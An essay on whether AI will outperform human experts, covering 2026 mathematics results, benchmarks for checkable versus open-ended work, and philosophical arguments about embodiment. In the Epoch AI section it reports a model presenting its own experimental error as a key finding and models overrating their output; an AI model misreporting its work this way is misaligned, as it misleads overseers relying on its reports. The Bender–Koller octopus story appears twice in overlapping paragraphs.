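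Over time, AI can get around some of these limits, such as by inventing a lab test to replace a slow animal study. Amodei therefore expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, but doubts that it could fit a century into one year. The argument for such a large speed-up is that a lack of ingenuity often delays great discoveries. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes.

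Some critics think Amodei overestimates what greater intelligence could achieve, and others think he underestimates it. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, treats human failings and institutions as a tighter constraint than Amodei does. Vinding observes that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster, and that most of our engines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 per cent of their maximum possible efficiency. But commenters in LessWrong's discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* saw no reason for AI to stop near the level of the best people. They also asked how anyone could be sure that the bottlenecks would remain after more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any subject.

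Most of this dispute is about how fast the world would change, which has little bearing on who would be the better expert. A cancer trial takes as long for a human oncologist as for a machine, and next month's weather is as unpredictable for people as for machines. Constraints imposed by people are different because they can apply to only one of the two. The law may let an oncologist prescribe a drug but forbid a machine to, and a patient may agree to a frightening operation if a doctor recommends it but refuse if a computer does.

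## How far AI has come, in checkable and in open-ended work

In checkable work, people or software can test a result quickly and reliably. Mathematics is the clearest case, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Open-ended tasks, such as choosing what to study or drawing a chart that readers will understand, have no such test. By the end of 2026, AI was far ahead of human experts at solving famous problems in mathematics but still behind them on much open-ended office work. People who follow the evidence closely disagree about how long experts will keep that lead.

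### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. Those zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

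Six weeks earlier, the best result had been much weaker. On 6 October OpenAI released AI-written solutions to hundreds of open problems, one of which showed that the function has no zeros beyond a certain line. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), this guarantees that mathematicians' formula for predicting the number of primes below a number *x* is wrong by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis lowers this limit to roughly *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10^16, the maximum error falls from about 100 trillion to about 100 million.

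Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with 20 rows, each is a sum of about 2.4 billion billion products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow, a specialist in computational complexity, called this the year's most important result in the field "for now".

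djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. The answer was 32 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. One might suspect that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, where a single lucky example settles the question. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, against a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

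Mathematicians all over the world had worked on these problems, in some cases for more than a century, so this compares AI with a whole profession.

AI still fails at most of the hard problems people give it. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and released results on 372, or 9 per cent. By the company's account, 63 per cent of those results were full solutions and 27 per cent settled special cases. About 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. Three proofs were soon withdrawn and 14 others needed repairs, which is normal in new mathematical research. The typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing on OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service. People had not solved these problems either, so the model's failures do not show that people are ahead.

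A mathematician's work includes explaining proofs as well as finding them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, Claude's attempts to write out the Riemann proof for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the code. A proof checker such as Lean can certify such a proof without anyone understanding why the theorem is true, but no comparable tool can check whether an explanation is good. Alpöge's expertise also played a major part in the November proof. He steered Claude through repeated attempts before it outpaced him near the end, whereas nearly all of OpenAI's October results came from a simple prompt.

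### Why checkable work came first

This lead comes partly from how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. If software can mark each attempt, the model can practise millions of times at little cost. Practice is slow and expensive when only an experienced lawyer can mark the work, and the lawyer may reward an answer for sounding right.

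In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined four measures of AI capability in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The speed-up coincided with reasoning models, which companies train heavily by reinforcement learning and which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores improved two to three times as fast as those of other models. But the three measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warned that progress might not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The fourth measure, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration even though software can score it. Progress therefore depends on what companies choose to train for as well as on whether a task is checkable.

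Even within checkable work, a model can be stronger in one field than another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's model scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. These differences are small compared with the 20 points between Claude Sonnet 3.5, at 130, and GPT-5, at 150.

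### Designing experiments

Scientists often use "taste" to mean the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It is a standard example of a skill AI was supposed to lack. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the part of taste that concerns experiments, using eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a small model.

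Jaffe and Sherburn split the work in two to separate research taste from programming skill. A researcher, either a person or the model under test, described each experiment in words and decided what to try next based on the results. A separate AI agent wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported back. Every researcher, human or AI, had the same coding agent and the same budget of 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to study the relevant literature beforehand. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for that problem.

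The main measure is how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score, so a model that needs 10 hours where an expert needs 20 is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that ratio, it would take about 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. An average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert, most of it salary. The experts could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results, so the test does not show whether an expert working with a model would beat the model alone.

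This is good evidence that AI can exercise a kind of judgement, but the problems were unusually tidy. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that software could score quickly and accurately, and the researcher could see a score after each experiment. Real research rarely offers such feedback, so they also made "messy" versions of four problems, in which the model had to work without the scores and without knowing exactly how its work would be marked. The efficiency of the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The experts had only done the tidy versions, so their performance might have dropped too, and with four problems the fall is not statistically significant.

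The transcripts also show that the best human experts began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress. An AI classifier checked 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a structural component that was new to the literature, so the models won by combining and adjusting known methods. It found none in the experts' submissions either, which may have more to do with the 40-hour problems than with either group. The test also did not cover choosing a problem, which many scientists would consider the most important part of taste.

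### A research group tests its own jobs

Epoch AI has also tested whether models could do its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that staff do regularly, including designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. In the October round, Epoch gave six models 11 such tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee, and a task counted as automated only if the work met all of them.

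The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece. The models also tended to meet the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

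Hong (2026) tested newer models in a second round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

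The failures in the two rounds have little to do with missing facts:

- **Misreading their own mistakes.** In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as a key finding about what the models could do.
- **Not knowing what to leave out.** Given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart. The staff designer's chart was clean and simple. In November, models still struggled to pick out the key findings in their research.
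- **Settling too early.** Models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.
- **Overrating their own work.** Models preferred their own output to better work by people.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, found the same weakness in Fable 5.2 when he asked it to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941 (Mollick, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). Mollick thought the result would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, and the next resembled a children's game. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but never noticed one by itself. The model is much better at meeting a stated standard than at noticing when its work falls short of an unstated one, as one would expect if its training had depended on external grading.

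The result that no model met the standard on any task may partly reflect which tasks were left in the test, though. Fable 5.1 had become good enough at making basic charts that Epoch AI partly automated that job and removed it from the test. If evaluators drop each task that AI masters, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI cannot do, however many it has mastered.

### Law, philosophy and the answer key

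In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about preparing for advanced AI, collects further evidence on work that is hard to check. He cites Harvey LAB, a test of realistic legal work. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 could not complete any of its tasks, but by November GPT-6.2 could complete about 16 per cent.

Todd also cites LMCA, a collection of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, assembled by the non-profit Redwood Research. Experts and models both score each argument for quality, and the test compares their scores. Models have improved steadily for three years, and if the trend continues they will match human experts in the first half of 2028.

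This test can show that a model judges arguments much as experts do, but not that it judges them better, because a model that noticed a flaw every expert had missed would score lower. Any test that uses expert opinion as the answer key has this problem. In mathematics, answers can be checked without relying on expert opinion, so a machine can visibly surpass the experts. In philosophy or literary criticism, evidence of superiority would have to come from somewhere else, such as experts changing their minds after reading the machine's reasons.

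Todd also cites evidence from readers and buyers. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI-written passages to ones by authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin more than half the time, and books that are more than a quarter AI-written now bring in about 10 per cent of book revenue. These figures show that people like AI writing well enough to choose it. But a quiz of short passages can't test whether AI can write a novel that critics would still admire in twenty years.

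### A growing chasm or a constant lag

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. They point out that most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use tasks whose success is easy to verify. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

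This is part of a broader position called "AI as Normal Technology". Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly. But they mainly argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the technology will. They want institutions to adapt, for instance by making drug testing faster, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Like most of the limits Amodei lists, slow institutions affect how fast the world changes more than whether AI or a human is the better expert, and only the chasm between checkable and open-ended work bears on that second question.

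The technology writer Ramez Naam has estimated the size of that gap. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures models by the length of the tasks they can finish, based on how long each task takes a person. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI's use inside their own companies. The extrapolations put the best models' horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam matches the extrapolation to the companies' particular models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

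Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work. Benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the difficulty in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". But an 80 per cent standard can also exaggerate the gap, because some requests in any workplace are impossible or badly described. If 15 per cent of requests are, a model has to succeed at 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. If a quarter are, even a perfect worker could complete only 75 per cent and would have no 80 per cent horizon. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his analysis, along with the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less of this data, is far ahead.

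Todd thinks the sceptics mistake AI's weaker performance on open-ended work for slow improvement. He thinks AI is a couple of years behind on such work but is catching up with human experts there too. He gives two reasons to expect this to continue. Tasks vary in how checkable they are, so the usual training methods still work on open-ended tasks but take longer. Some of what a model learns from checkable tasks also carries over to others. He estimates that four more years of existing trends would probably make AI superhuman at many tasks that are hard to verify, and that more efficient learning algorithms could do so much sooner. He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

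The evidence from recent models is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Fable 5.2 is stronger than the cheaper Opus 5.5 on difficult technical projects, but loses to it on two tests in which a judge rates the finished work. This suggests that progress on hard problems does not automatically improve the quality people see in a report. But Fable 5.2 improved greatly on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects.

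### Being worse and improving slowly

An example with invented numbers shows how Todd's claim differs from the chasm. Suppose AI is now twice as good as experts at checkable work and half as good at open-ended work, and that its skill at checkable work doubles every year. Then it was as good as experts at checkable work one year ago, and half as good two years ago. Its open-ended work is only now at that level, so it lags checkable work by two years.

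| | Open-ended skill doubles every year | Open-ended skill doubles every four years |
|---|---|---|
| Lag today | 2 years | 2 years |
| AI reaches experts at open-ended work | in 1 year | in 4 years |
| Lag when it does | 2 years | 5 years |

The two columns are identical today, so a test given once, however realistic, can't distinguish them. The rejected papers and Epoch AI's 65 per cent show that AI is worse than experts at open-ended work, but showing that the gap is growing requires results from at least two dates. A third possibility is that progress on open-ended work levels off below the experts, which would look like either column in its early stages.

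Naam notes that OpenAI's internal task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, it is the most serious evidence against Todd, since it concerns the rate of improvement in real work. But it covers only four months at one company, and the tasks may have changed. People tend to give harder work to better tools, which would make the tools seem not to be improving even if they were.

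A cleaner method is to run the same tasks with and without a visible score, on models of different ages. TasteVal did this on a small scale, with tidy versions of its tasks that showed a score and messy versions that didn't. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 5.0, efficiency on the tidy versions rose from 0.14 to 1.12 times the experts' level, a factor of 8. On the messy versions it rose from 0.057 to 0.54, a factor of about 9.5. Both models did considerably worse without the score, but the improvement between them was no slower. Todd predicts this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak because the test covered only two models and four problems, with very wide margins of error. Repeating it with more models, and with experts who also work without the score, would do more to settle the dispute than another benchmark of either kind.

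The apparent rate of progress can also depend on what is measured. On TasteVal, the efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Todd cites this speed-up as evidence of rapid progress in research taste. But in the same runs, the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months throughout.

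Scoring rules can also make rates of progress hard to compare. Suppose a legal task has 20 requirements and counts as complete only if the model meets all of them. A model that meets each one 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will complete about 1 per cent of tasks. At 90 per cent it will complete 12 per cent, and at 95 per cent, 36 per cent. Steady improvement on individual requirements then looks like years of almost no progress followed by a sudden jump. Epoch AI's results would also look very different under this rule, because a model that met 82 per cent of the requirements would have completed no tasks. A fair comparison would require the checkable and open-ended tests to use the same scoring rule, each have a human standard, and each keep a fixed set of tasks, including those AI has already mastered.

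### What few tests measure

All of these tests concern work that ends in a file: a proof, a contract, a chart, an essay or a set of experimental results. None of TasteVal's problems requires the researcher to coordinate with others in real time. Mollick's standard for general intelligence covers intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, and he notes that it leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people and most actual jobs.

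Commercial interest further limits which fields are measured. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a benchmark of the eleven fields they consider most valuable for advanced AI, including chip design, biology, law and finance. The best model scored 12 per cent when the benchmark launched in early November, so AI has plenty of room to improve even in these fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain that the 206 tasks deliberately omit fields such as government and real estate, because the benchmark covers the areas where they expect AI to have the most impact. That choice is reasonable for investors, but it means the benchmark does not measure AI's ability in politics.

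Care, negotiation and manual work are also much harder to test. An evaluator can give the same contract to six models and 24 lawyers, but cannot repeat the same test with a frightened patient, because the patient changes with each encounter. A negotiation depends on the other side, who may behave differently if they learn they are facing a machine. A test of manual work measures the robot as well as the AI's reasoning. Researchers have studied some of the skills involved, such as forecasting and persuasion, but a nurse or a diplomat has to combine them over months with the same people.

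The evidence is therefore thinnest in the fields where having a body or having lived a human life seems most likely to matter. Todd's examples from law, finance, philosophy and fiction show that AI is improving at work that someone can collect and grade afterwards. No score in mathematics, and few scores in office work, can establish whether AI is also improving at bedside care.

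## What a body contributes to thought

Nurses, surgeons and diplomats all have bodies, and many philosophers and psychologists think this matters because thinking itself depends on having one. If they are right, machines might fall short in the very fields where tests of AI are scarcest. But the literature contains three different claims, and writers often offer evidence for one as if it supported another:

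- The *shaping* claim is that a creature's body influences which concepts it forms.
- The *participation* claim is that bodily processes, such as gestures and gut feelings, are part of thinking itself.
- The *necessity* claim is that nothing without a body can be intelligent.

Bodies could both shape human concepts and take part in human thinking. People probably count in tens because they have ten fingers, and a child who adds on her fingers does part of the calculation with them. Other minds may be able to do without a body, since a computer adds without fingers and counts in binary.

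Only the necessity claim would rule out superhuman AI altogether. The other two could matter in particular fields, if experts there rely on a concept or process the machine lacks.

### Perception, metaphor and gut feeling

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty argued in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) that we do not first receive raw sensations and then work out what they mean. We perceive through a "lived body" that is already dealing with the things around it. One of his examples is a blind man's cane. A practised user feels the kerb at the tip of the cane, not a pressure in the palm, so the cane has become something he perceives with. (Hubert Dreyfus later drew on Merleau-Ponty to argue that practical skill does not consist of following rules.)

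This describes human perception, and it supports the participation claim. In *Focusing On The Brain, Ignoring the Body* (2013), Alessandro Colarossi derives the necessity claim from it and concludes that AI is "doomed to failure". Colarossi borrows an example from the science writers Sandra and Matthew Blakeslee, who say that a kitten carried everywhere, so that it sees but never moves by itself, would be effectively blind for life. The example seems to come from a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which one kitten walked in circles and pulled another along in a basket. The passenger failed tests such as avoiding a steep drop, but it recovered after about two days of walking freely. The experiment shows that kittens need movement to learn to use their eyes, but it doesn't show that intelligence needs a body. Colarossi's example of a bodiless machine is *The Sims*, a video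 game whose characters follow scripts and never learn, which makes it a poor model of programs that act and improve based on the results.

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson made the best-known case for the shaping claim, arguing that people use metaphor to build abstract concepts out of bodily experience. We speak of *grasping* an idea as we would a cup, and of a deadline *approaching* as a person would. On their account, we say prices *rise* because a pile gets taller when we add to it. A creature that floated in open water and never stacked anything might think of quantity differently.

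Even if Lakoff and Johnson are entirely right about where these concepts came from, we would learn little about machines from it. A language model can pick up the metaphor from the millions of sentences English speakers have written in which prices climb and fall, much as a teenager can learn to say "hang up" without ever having seen a phone that hangs.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio supplied evidence that the body participates in thought. Some patients with damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes keep their memory and logic but make terrible decisions. Damasio once offered such a patient two dates for the next appointment. The patient spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each, then readily agreed when Damasio picked one. Damasio's explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that bodily signals such as a tightening stomach normally mark options as good or bad,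 and that these patients can no longer use these signals.

But Damasio's patients had damage to their brains. In 2001 the psychologists North and O'Carroll gave the gambling task his group had used to people with severe spinal injuries, whose brains receive much less feedback from the body. They did about as well as uninjured people. This result is compatible with Damasio's theory, which holds that the brain can also simulate the body's response. If simulation is enough, though, a machine might be able to do it too.

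### Being asked for the salt

Damasio has since applied these ideas to AI with a group led by the neuroscientist Akila Kadambi. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of embodiment. External embodiment is perceiving and acting in the physical world, as a robot does. Internal embodiment is monitoring and regulating one's own states, such as hunger, temperature and fatigue. AI researchers have worked almost entirely on the external kind, but Kadambi and colleagues think the internal kind is just as important, partly because they expect it to make AI safer.

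They also argue that signals from inside the body differ in kind from sights and sounds. The light reaching your eyes can vary a millionfold between moonlight and midday without harming you, but a change of a few degrees in body temperature can kill you. To stay alive, an organism therefore has to act on internal signals such as hunger, not just register them.

Kadambi and colleagues' main example is a dinner guest who hears "Where is the salt?" The guest knows where their own hand is, how to grip a salt shaker, how to plan the reach, and that the speaker wants the salt, not a description of its location. Kadambi and colleagues say that none of this happens in a multimodal language model, which they say only labels and classifies.

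Passing the salt when asked combines several abilities, and a machine may have some of them without the others. Recognising a polite request takes social knowledge that text conveys well, and any current chatbot can explain what the speaker wants. Reaching for the salt requires controlling an arm, which some robots now learn to do. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) describes models that train on recordings of real robot movements as well as on text and images. Bakshi objects that this reverses human development, because a child handles cups long before learning the word, while these systems learn "cup" and "gently" from the internet and attach movements to them afterwards. The difference is real, but Bakshi gives no evidence that the order affects how well the robot passes the salt.

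That leaves the guest's internal state. Being tired or thirsty may affect how quickly the guest responds and how they feel about being asked, but it is harder to see why it would affect whether they understand the request.

### The dictionary and the octopus

A different argument starts from language. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols get their meaning, a question now known as the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary will find each character defined only by other characters. They could look up characters forever without discovering that one of them means "horse". For symbols to have meaning, at least some must connect to something other than symbols. This connection is called grounding.

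A language model trained only on text looks like someone who has only a dictionary to learn a language from. By Bakshi's account, Harnad argued in 2024 that adding pictures only produces a Chinese–image dictionary, because the model also receives the images as coded numbers. This seems too strict. When a person sees a horse, the eye too sends the brain only patterns of nerve impulses, which are about the horse partly because the horse caused them. A photograph of a horse has the same sort of causal link to the horse.

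The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with a story in 2020. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to almost anything. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

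Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagine an octopus that taps the cable between two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages and then replies to A in B's place. When A describes a new invention, a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can reply that this is a great idea, because B used to say such things. But it could not help A build one, because it has no notion of what rope or coconuts are. When a bear attacks and A grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus has nothing useful to say.

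The story contains a prediction about performance as well as a claim about meaning, and the prediction has not held up. Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got nonsense. A current model gives sensible advice. The octopus had only overheard two people chatting, while models are trained on a large part of what humanity has written, including a good deal by people who have encountered bears. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that even GPT-3, from 2020, learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years.

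Bender and Koller can reply that an octopus that knows nothing of bears may give good advice about them without understanding it. This preserves their claim about meaning, but if the octopus can advise A as well as an experienced woodsman can, the woodsman's understanding no longer gives him an advantage.

### Grounding without a body

Suppose that symbols do need grounding. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that a machine can have it without a body. By embodiment they mean a presence in physical space. By grounding they mean a consistent, causal tie between symbols and something outside them. They take intelligence to consist of four abilities and ask what each requires:

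- **Prediction** requires no grounding at all, since language models learned to predict text from text alone.
- **Motivation** requires a way of ranking some situations above others. Symbols don't rank themselves, so the ranking has to come from outside, for instance from a person's goals.
- **Understanding causes** requires acting and seeing what changes.
- **Learning from experience** requires a ranking of outcomes and repeated attempts to reach the better ones.

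The last three require something outside the symbols, but it can be digital. A program that edits a file, runs it and reads the error message has acted on its surroundings and seen the result. For this program, the word "file" refers to something it can change and check. Ma and Narayanan imagine such an agent having to earn a set amount of money online by fixing code and selling small programs. A human assistant transfers the money and gets past websites that block bots, but all the ideas come from the agent.

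They also respond to the view, which they trace to Damasio, that intelligence comes from the struggle to stay alive. They argue that survival made animals intelligent because it is a hard, long-lasting goal in a changing environment, and that other goals could be as hard.

Ma and Narayanan's conclusion depends on how they define intelligence. They allow that physical intuition may require a body and reply that intelligence does not require it. This is reasonable as a definition, but it does not support the claim that AI would exceed experts in *every* field, because physiotherapists and firefighters need physical intuition. They also concede that AI will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a rich digital environment is hard to build. That now seems to concede too much, since the most capable systems of 2026 have been language models working on computers.

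Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, has written a paper proposing 23 things that a general intelligence would need, including embodiment. Yet even he judges that the claim that embodiment is necessary goes "beyond the available evidence". He defends the more moderate claim that bodily experience provides mental structures that training on language alone cannot. Experiments can test this claim, though the paper is one author's argument and not a systematic review.

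*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) comes closer to the necessity claim. It lists embodiment among the essential ingredients of the highest human achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories, and attributes the present limits of chatbots to their lack of a body and, apparently, of awareness. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude, which has no body, is now a counterexample to the general idea. Claude relied on Alpöge's guidance and on mathematics that people with bodies had created, but it helped go beyond them without a body of its own.

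### Figures made of moving dots

Kadambi and colleagues offer experimental evidence too. In 1973 the psychologist Gunnar Johansson filmed people in the dark with small lights on their joints. A single frame looks like scattered dots, but once the dots move, viewers see a person walking or dancing. Kadambi and colleagues showed a still dot figure to multimodal models, and one described it as a constellation. The later Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better. But UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body.'* reports that even the best models failed when the picture was turned by 20 degrees. Kadambi told USC Chan, part of the University of Southern California, that AI doesn't truly understand the world "because it does not experience the real world".

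Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, then ran a larger test with 228 recorded actions, from mopping a floor to shaking hands. Six models chose among three descriptions of each action, so guessing would score 33 per cent. The models averaged 38 per cent on actions by one person and 35 per cent on actions by two, while people scored about 93 per cent.

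The test has weaknesses. Only two people took part, and each model was given just eight consecutive frames, in small, coarse images. At 30 frames a second, that is about a quarter of a second, which may not be enough to tell mopping from sweeping.

The larger problem is the step from "models fail" to "models fail because they have no bodies". The same generation of models is bad at movement of every kind:

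- In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), people identified the direction of a camera's movement 98 per cent of the time. Eight models scored between 14 and 24 per cent, and guessing would score 17.
- In *Lost in Motion* (2026), models could not follow the reading on a moving gauge. They often reported the same value for several frames and then jumped to another.
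- In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026), shuffling the frames of a video hardly changed how well such models read the emotions in it. Specialised video programs lost 15 to 16 per cent of their score.

Reading a gauge doesn't require a human body. The AI models seem to treat a video as a set of separate still images, which alone would prevent them from recognizing figures that only movement reveals.

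In *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, Kumar and Giese (2026) built a network with a separate pathway for motion. They trained it on ordinary videos of five actions, such as push-ups and lunges, so guessing would score 20 per cent. Then, without further training, they tested it on versions that kept only the movement and replaced the whole picture with visual noise or random dots.

| | Noise videos | Random-dot videos |
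|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 79% |
| Network with motion pathway | 68% | 64% |
| Same network without it | 25% | 20% |

The network has no body, yet its motion pathway accounts for most of the difference between guessing and human performance. The test covered only five actions and did not use figures made of joint dots. But *Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action* (2024) describes another network that learned from ordinary videos and could then recognise joint-dot figures.

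Evidence from people also counts against the bodily explanation. UCLA Health attributes human success to a lifetime of bodily experience, yet mentions that even newborns, who haven't had that experience, recognise these displays. In the best-known study of newborns, the moving dots showed a walking hen, not a person. In 2016 the psychologists Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested people born with missing or very short arms. The participants recognised and predicted other people's arm movements as well as anyone else, although they had never made those movements.

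All the model scores come from systems released before the summer of 2026, and the newest in the test of 228 actions, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025. Current models may do much better, even without bodies.

### Rating the smell of a flower

Word ratings test Bakshi's moderate claim more directly. Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate how strongly they experience a word's meaning through each sense and through movements of each part of the body. "Flower" scores high on sight and smell and low on foot movements. In a study published in its final form in a journal in 2025, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same instructions for 4,442 English words. They then correlated the models' ratings with people's, where 1 means that the model and people ranked the words in the same order and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated.

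The median correlation between GPT-4's and people's ratings of words was 0.77 for features such as how pleasant a word is or how easy it is to imagine, and 0.57 for features related to the senses and movement. This is what one would expect if text conveys feelings and abstract qualities better than bodily ones.

The older GPT-3.5 scored only 0.35 for the senses and movement. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, and its ratings improved most on the features closest to vision. The correlation for sight rose from 0.27 to 0.76. The two models differ in other ways, so images may not fully explain the improvement, but if they do, a camera supplied much of what GPT-3.5 lacked. On sight, touch, taste and sensations from inside the body, GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with each other. It fell short of that level on hearing, smell and most kinds of movement.

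Later studies suggest that text contains more of this information than the models' answers showed. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected ratings from Mandarin speakers and predicted them with a simple statistical model that used only how the words occur in text. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.62 on average, with better results for sight and hearing than for taste and smell. The new ratings also correlated at 0.62 with ratings from other Mandarin speakers in an earlier study. The two figures cover different sets of words, but they suggest that predictions from text can match people's ratings nearly as well as separate groups of people match each other.

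In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, GPT-4o-mini, extra training on people's ratings of how strongly words relate to 11 senses and body parts. Its ratings of other words then correlated with people's at above 0.8 for 7 of the 11. Taste improved least, reaching 0.56. A version trained only on Dutch ratings of the senses also got better at rating how much English words involve movement, so it had not just memorized answers. But a version trained on questions and answers instead of ratings improved much less, which suggests that some of the gain came from getting better at the rating task itself.

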